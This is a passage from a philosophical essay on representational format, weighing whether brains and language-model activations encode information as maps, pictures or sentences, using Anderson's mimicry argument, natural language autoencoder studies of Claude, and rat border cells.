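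Anderson illustrated this with an experiment by Lynn Cooper and Roger Shepard, in which people judged whether a tilted letter was normal or mirror-reversed. People generally took longer the further the letter was from upright, as if they were turning a mental picture. In a picture model, the letter is a grid of ones and zeros that turns by a small angle at each step. In Anderson's alternative, the letter is a list of propositions describing its strokes and their lengths and angles, and each step changes the angles by the same small amount. For a letter tilted by 120 degrees, both models take twelve steps of 10 degrees. Anderson thought that assuming a number changes slowly was no more arbitrary than assuming a picture turns slowly.

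The second system may have to work faster, because it must finish any translating in the time the first system takes for one step. Anderson replied that psychologists knew too little about the brain to rule out that speed, and that there is usually a simpler process than translating back and forth, as there is for the letters.

In the same year, Hayes-Roth (1978) objected in *Distinguishing theories of representation* that Anderson's theorem didn't support his conclusions. Hayes-Roth listed five fallacies, including the assumption that an invertible function connects the states of rival theories. This assumption would fail if, for example, two slightly different pictures of a letter had the same list of strokes, because the list wouldn't determine which picture was the right one.

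Anderson accepted that opening the brain and watching it operate on pictures or propositions would seem to settle the issue. Researchers can do something like this with a neural network, because they can record every number it computes. But they can also translate their descriptions of those numbers from one format into the other. One researcher might describe the Othello network's activations as a grid and another as sixty-four short sentences, and each could describe the later layers as operating on the format they chose.

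Interventions on parts of a state are more informative. Anderson's translation matches whole states but need not match their parts. The picture and list models give the same answers about every letter in the experiment, but they respond differently to small internal changes. Changing one cell from 1 to 0 in the picture leaves a small gap in a stroke, while changing one proposition in the list can alter the length of a whole stroke.

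A defender of the mimicry argument could look for a translation that also matches the parts, so that every small change in one model has a counterpart in the other. But then the two models would have the same separable parts, affecting one another in the same ways, and it would be unclear how a picture still differed from a list. Anderson himself sympathised with the view that the distinction becomes almost meaningless when two systems' operations match exactly.

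### Format as a pattern of constraints

Camp uses Anderson's paper to make the question about maps more precise. She agrees that a format involves processes as well as marks. To identify a format, we need to know how users access and manipulate a representation, what other representations the system can produce, and how changing one part affects the content of the whole.

She also objects to Anderson's definition of a proposition. He required a proposition to have a truth value, to be independent of any particular way of expressing it, and to follow rules of formation. Maps, graphs and diagrams meet all three conditions, so the definition makes maps propositional by stipulation. It was good enough to separate propositions from mental pictures, but it can't help decide whether a network's representation of a board is a map or a list of sentences.

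Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani's computational account, which identifies a format with the constraints on a system's vehicles, leads to a similar view. A difference between vehicles matters to the format only if later processes respond to it. For example, the voltages in a computer vary continuously, but its circuits treat every voltage as either a 0 or a 1.

Researchers can use this to separate experiments that test a format from those that only decode information. Reading latitudes or board positions with a probe is decoding. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim's experiments on days of the week tested the format, because they showed that the model hardly responds to positions between the days.

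Changing single squares in the Othello network tests how one part of its representation constrains another. The squares can vary separately, which both a list and a grid allow. The experiments on family relations distinguish better between the formats, because researchers could swap two people's roles, as one would expect if roles are independent of their fillers. In the texts about boxes, marking an object as removed made it a less likely answer for every box. This is also a constraint between parts, but neither an accurate map nor an accurate list would have it.

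In *Frames of Discovery and the Format of Cognitive Representation*, Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani say they think comparisons with public maps and sentences are useful at most as first guesses. They question the inference from object files to a separate mental symbol for "that". Tracking could instead rely on several properties at once and fail only if they all change together, which rarely happens. This would explain why people can keep tracking an object whose colour changes, without supposing a word-like part. The two explanations differ only in that rare case, so experimenters could test them by changing all the relevant properties at once.

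The computational account can make only a limited contribution to a theory of belief. Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani apply it to the states that cognitive scientists and AI researchers study, and explicitly leave aside the formats of states in everyday psychology, which include beliefs. If researchers established that a network's codes constrain one another as the parts of a map do, they would still need a theory that connects those codes to beliefs. Fodor's belief box is such a theory for sentences, and map theorists need an equivalent.

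### English text from activations

A method from 2026 makes it tempting to read a format directly off a network's activations. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained pairs of language models to translate activations into English and back. One model, the verbalizer, receives an activation h and writes a description z. The other, the reconstructor, receives only z and tries to rebuild h. Training reduces the average of

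‖h − AR(z)‖<sup>2</sup>,

the squared distance between the original activation and AR(z), the reconstructor's version. For three Claude models, the descriptions eventually preserved enough information to account for 60% to 80% of the variation in activations.

Anthropic's announcement of the method, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), says that activations encode "Claude's thoughts" and that the method turns those thoughts into text. If the activations can be rebuilt from the resulting sentences, it might seem that the thoughts were already sentences.

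But the method would produce sentences whatever the format of the activations. Before the main training, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 write summaries of the text leading up to each activation, and they trained both models on these summaries. The verbalizer's descriptions kept the summaries' short paragraphs and bold headings afterwards. A penalty also discouraged the verbalizer from drifting into unreadable text. The researchers note that the reconstruction objective doesn't itself require readable descriptions. With a different starting point, one could train a decoder to draw pictures and a reconstructor to interpret them, and a good score wouldn't show that the activations were pictures. Similarly, anyone can plot the coordinates from Gurnee and Tegmark's probes as a map of the world, but the researchers supply the two-dimensional surface on which the cities are plotted.

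The descriptions do convey information. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Qwen3-8B judged things such as the age group of a blog's author or the native language of an essay's writer. The researchers asked in 32 ways, and for almost all of them the model was more accurate working from descriptions of four to eight of its own activations than from the original text.

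Several results suggest that the descriptions match the content of activations much better than their structure. Shuffling the points in a description, paraphrasing it or translating it into French made reconstruction only slightly worse. So the reconstructor hardly depends on the order of the points or the English wording, which is some evidence that the activations aren't English sentences but no evidence against Mentalese.

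The verbalizer also describes activations that no text produced. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports tests on activations that researchers built by adding and subtracting the codes for words, as in "king" minus "man" plus "woman". The descriptions mostly named the target of the analogy and rarely mentioned the subtracted word, which is reasonable for a decoder that describes what an activation resembles. So a fluent description can come from an activation that researchers assembled themselves, and it need not mention the parts they used.

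In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that a description can pick out an activation while misdescribing what the activation does. For example, "the state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both pick out Texas, but only the first suggests why Texas matters when a model works out the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They prefer evidence from interventions, such as an earlier experiment in which researchers replaced a "Texas" feature with one for California and Claude Haiku 3.5 answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin".

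Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' checks support this distinction. Deleting a true claim about the input text from a description generally harmed reconstruction more than deleting a false one. Among false claims, deleting one related to the text did more harm than deleting an unrelated one. Šekrst and Geld point out that we would expect this order if the score rewarded closeness to the activation rather than truth. The rate of false claims also stayed about the same throughout training.

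Editing a description and using it to change the network gives stronger evidence. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet that would normally end in "rabbit". Researchers changed the description's theme from rabbits to mice, rebuilt activations from both versions, and added the difference to the model's own activation. This changed the rhyme about half the time. In another test, they changed "reward" to "penalty" in descriptions of a prompt that rewarded even numbers, and the model gave odd numbers much more often.

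These edits show that researchers can use the descriptions to find states that affect the model's behaviour. But an unordered set of concepts could explain both results, because the researchers replaced one set of concepts with another. A better test of format would keep the words and swap their roles. Researchers could change "even numbers are rewarded and odd numbers are penalized" to "odd numbers are rewarded and even numbers are penalized", and check whether the model's choices reverse. If similar swaps worked for doctors and lawyers, or for parents and children, that would be evidence that the activations encode roles as a sentence does.

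### When a network implements a language of thought

Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that a network with structured representations, such as one that passed these tests, would only implement a mind that thinks in sentences, much as a computer's circuits implement a program. This argument made more sense when the main rivals to inner sentences were networks without structured representations. Maps have structure too, so a structured network could be implementing a map.

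To say that a network implements sentences, researchers need a way of reading sentences off its activations. Let g(a) be the sentence they read from activation a, let N be what the next few layers do to the activation, and let R be a rule of inference, such as the one that takes "P and Q" to "P". The network implements the rule if

g(N(a)) = R(g(a)).

That is, reading a sentence after the layers have done their work gives the same result as reading it beforehand and applying the rule.

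This condition is too easy to meet if researchers can choose any g after seeing the results. They could then use a huge table that assigns whatever sentence makes the equation true, and "implementation" would only redescribe the network. The claim becomes testable if they fix a fairly simple g using some sentences, then check whether the equation also holds for new sentences and for activations they have altered. McCoy and colleagues came fairly close to this test when they edited sentences, since their formula also worked for new combinations of words and roles. But they were testing how the network represents structure, and a language of thought also needs rules that operate on that structure.

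The claim also has more content if it requires particular machinery. Fodor's classical version compares the mind to a digital computer, which has a memory separate from its processor and runs stored programs on digital symbols. Piccinini's *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought* argues that different versions of the hypothesis need different hardware, and that evidence about the nervous system rules out the classical version and best supports a nonclassical one. Defenders can therefore keep the hypothesis by requiring less of the hardware, but they then have to specify what a system without that hardware could not do.

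Errors provide another test. A program that looks up entries in a list should not confuse neighbouring entries, yet language models do confuse items whose binding tags are close together. A defender of the language of thought could treat this as noise in the hardware, which is fair if errors are rare and the sentence-based account predicts nearly everything else. If researchers keep needing the positions of the tags to predict the model's answers, the sentences explain less than defenders of the implementation reply suggest.

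Quilty-Dunn and colleagues hold that the six properties of a language of thought cluster together, which leads to a riskier prediction. If a model's roles are independent of their fillers, researchers should be more likely than usual to find a general code for "not" in it. If they repeatedly found models with independent roles but neither logical operators nor predicates, the properties would look less like a natural cluster. Defenders could still say that each network implements its own partial language of thought, but the hypothesis would then be harder to test.

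### Predicates in the brains of rats

Neuroscientists disagree in a similar way about the cells that help rats navigate. Kazanina and Poeppel (2023) argue in *The neural ingredients for a language of thought are available* that these cells, usually cited as evidence for mental maps, provide the basic parts of a language of thought.

Kazanina and Poeppel's main example is the border cell, which fires when the animal is right next to a boundary. They interpret it as the predicate BOUNDARY(X), which is true if the place X that the cell monitors contains a boundary. The cell seems to respond to boundaries in an abstract way. If experimenters change a square enclosure into a circular one, the cell's response follows the wall, and it may also respond to a new wall inside the enclosure. Other cells would provide predicates such as OBJECT(X) and LANDMARK(X). Kazanina and Poeppel take the navigation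 system as an example of how neurons could implement symbols, and they don't claim that all thought is spatial or that the brain has no other formats.

van Bree (2024), in *Why the neural ingredients for a language of thought are not like spatial cells*, replies with four objections. The first is that some cells stop responding to any location when the animal enters a new environment. A language of thought needs symbols that are available for reuse, so a cell that loses its meaning in this way can't be one of them. It doesn't help much to say that the symbol belongs to a whole population of cells, which is van Bree's fourth objection, because the population's membership changes too. Some unknown mechanism must assign roles to cells, and van Bree thinks that this mechanism is where to look for the ingredients of a language of thought.

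A second objection is that Kazanina and Poeppel explain the predicates but not what fills them. If a cell stands for BOUNDARY(X), something must represent the location X and insert it into the predicate. This seems the most serious objection, and it resembles Quilty-Dunn and colleagues' point that a single node can mean that John smokes without having a part for John. The researchers chose a notation, BOUNDARY(X), that separates the boundary from its location, but when a border cell fires at a wall, the firing need not contain a separate part for each.

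The remaining objection, about how the parts combine, is van Bree's observation that {Border(West), Object(South), Place(East)} seems to describe the same surroundings in any order, whereas "John loves Mary" differs from "Mary loves John". This comparison isn't quite fair, because "the border is to the west and the object is to the south" also keeps its meaning when its clauses are reversed. Exchanging John and Mary is more like exchanging the locations to give Border(South) and Object(West), which describes different surroundings. The example therefore doesn't show that the cells lack compositional structure. However, exchanging two locations on a map also changes the surroundings it describes, so this result doesn't favour a language of thought over a map.

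*The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition* challenges the importance of these kinds of cell more generally. One reviewer thought its computer models raised the possibility that strongly selective cells aren't essential for encoding certain features, though the models couldn't establish much about the brain. If so, the cells that look most like words may only be the ones researchers can label most easily.

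Some researchers thus call much the same system of cells a map, others call it a set of predicates, and Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani say it is neither. They add that place cells also seem to take part in tasks about "distances" between concepts, so even the link with space is loose. The three sides largely agree about when the cells fire, but to make progress on the format, they would need to know how the rest of the brain uses the firing and whether a location can be detached from one predicate and attached to another.

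### Evidence against several formats

Many philosophers and psychologists are pluralists, who hold that one mind can use several formats. Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani give the example of remembering a birthday party. On one theory, the brain compresses a detailed record into a gist, then uses general knowledge to fill in the details when the person remembers the party. The gist has fewer distinct states and can vary in fewer ways than the detailed record, so on their account its format is different. A language model may likewise use one format in its early layers and another in its later ones.

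Pluralism is plausible, but it can easily be used to accept any result. Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani allow researchers to distinguish formats more or less finely, depending on what they want to explain, but recognise that very fine distinctions would prevent useful generalisations. Such distinctions would also make pluralism trivially true, because nearly every system would have several formats. Researchers therefore need to decide how large a difference between formats must be to count before they test for one.

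Anderson suggested that efficiency could be a reason to posit several formats, and parsimony a reason to posit only one. The programming language Interlisp had lists for symbolic structures, arrays for data with dimensions, and strings for sequences. A programmer could store an array as a list, but the program would run much more slowly. By analogy, Anderson thought that minds would have evolved separate formats for spatial, verbal and abstract information. However, a single format is the more parsimonious theory if the same laws govern how people process every kind of information. In Anderson's memory experiments, verbal descriptions and faces interfered with each other, and the interference followed the same principles for both.

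He also warned against inferring formats from differences in performance. Some experiments found that the right half of the brain was better at spatial tasks and the left half at verbal ones. The two halves might store information in different formats, but they might also apply different procedures to information in the same format. He doubted that efficiency or parsimony could show what the mind's formats were, even if they could show that it had two.

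The same warning applies to language models. Suppose that erasing the dimensions that carry binding tags stops a model from correctly answering who lives in Italy but doesn't affect its answers about where Italy is. This would show that the model stores the two kinds of information separately, but not that they have different formats, since two sentences in a notebook are also stored separately and have the same format.

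A better test would make similar changes to each kind of information and compare the effects. If positions are map-like, shifting a town's encoded position north should change the model's answers about where the town lies relative to many others. If bindings are sentence-like, attaching Greg to a different town should change the model's answers about where Greg lives and whatever follows from that, but not about how the towns are positioned relative to one another. Pluralism would lose support if both changes spread in the same way, or if a single set of operations handled both kinds of information equally well.
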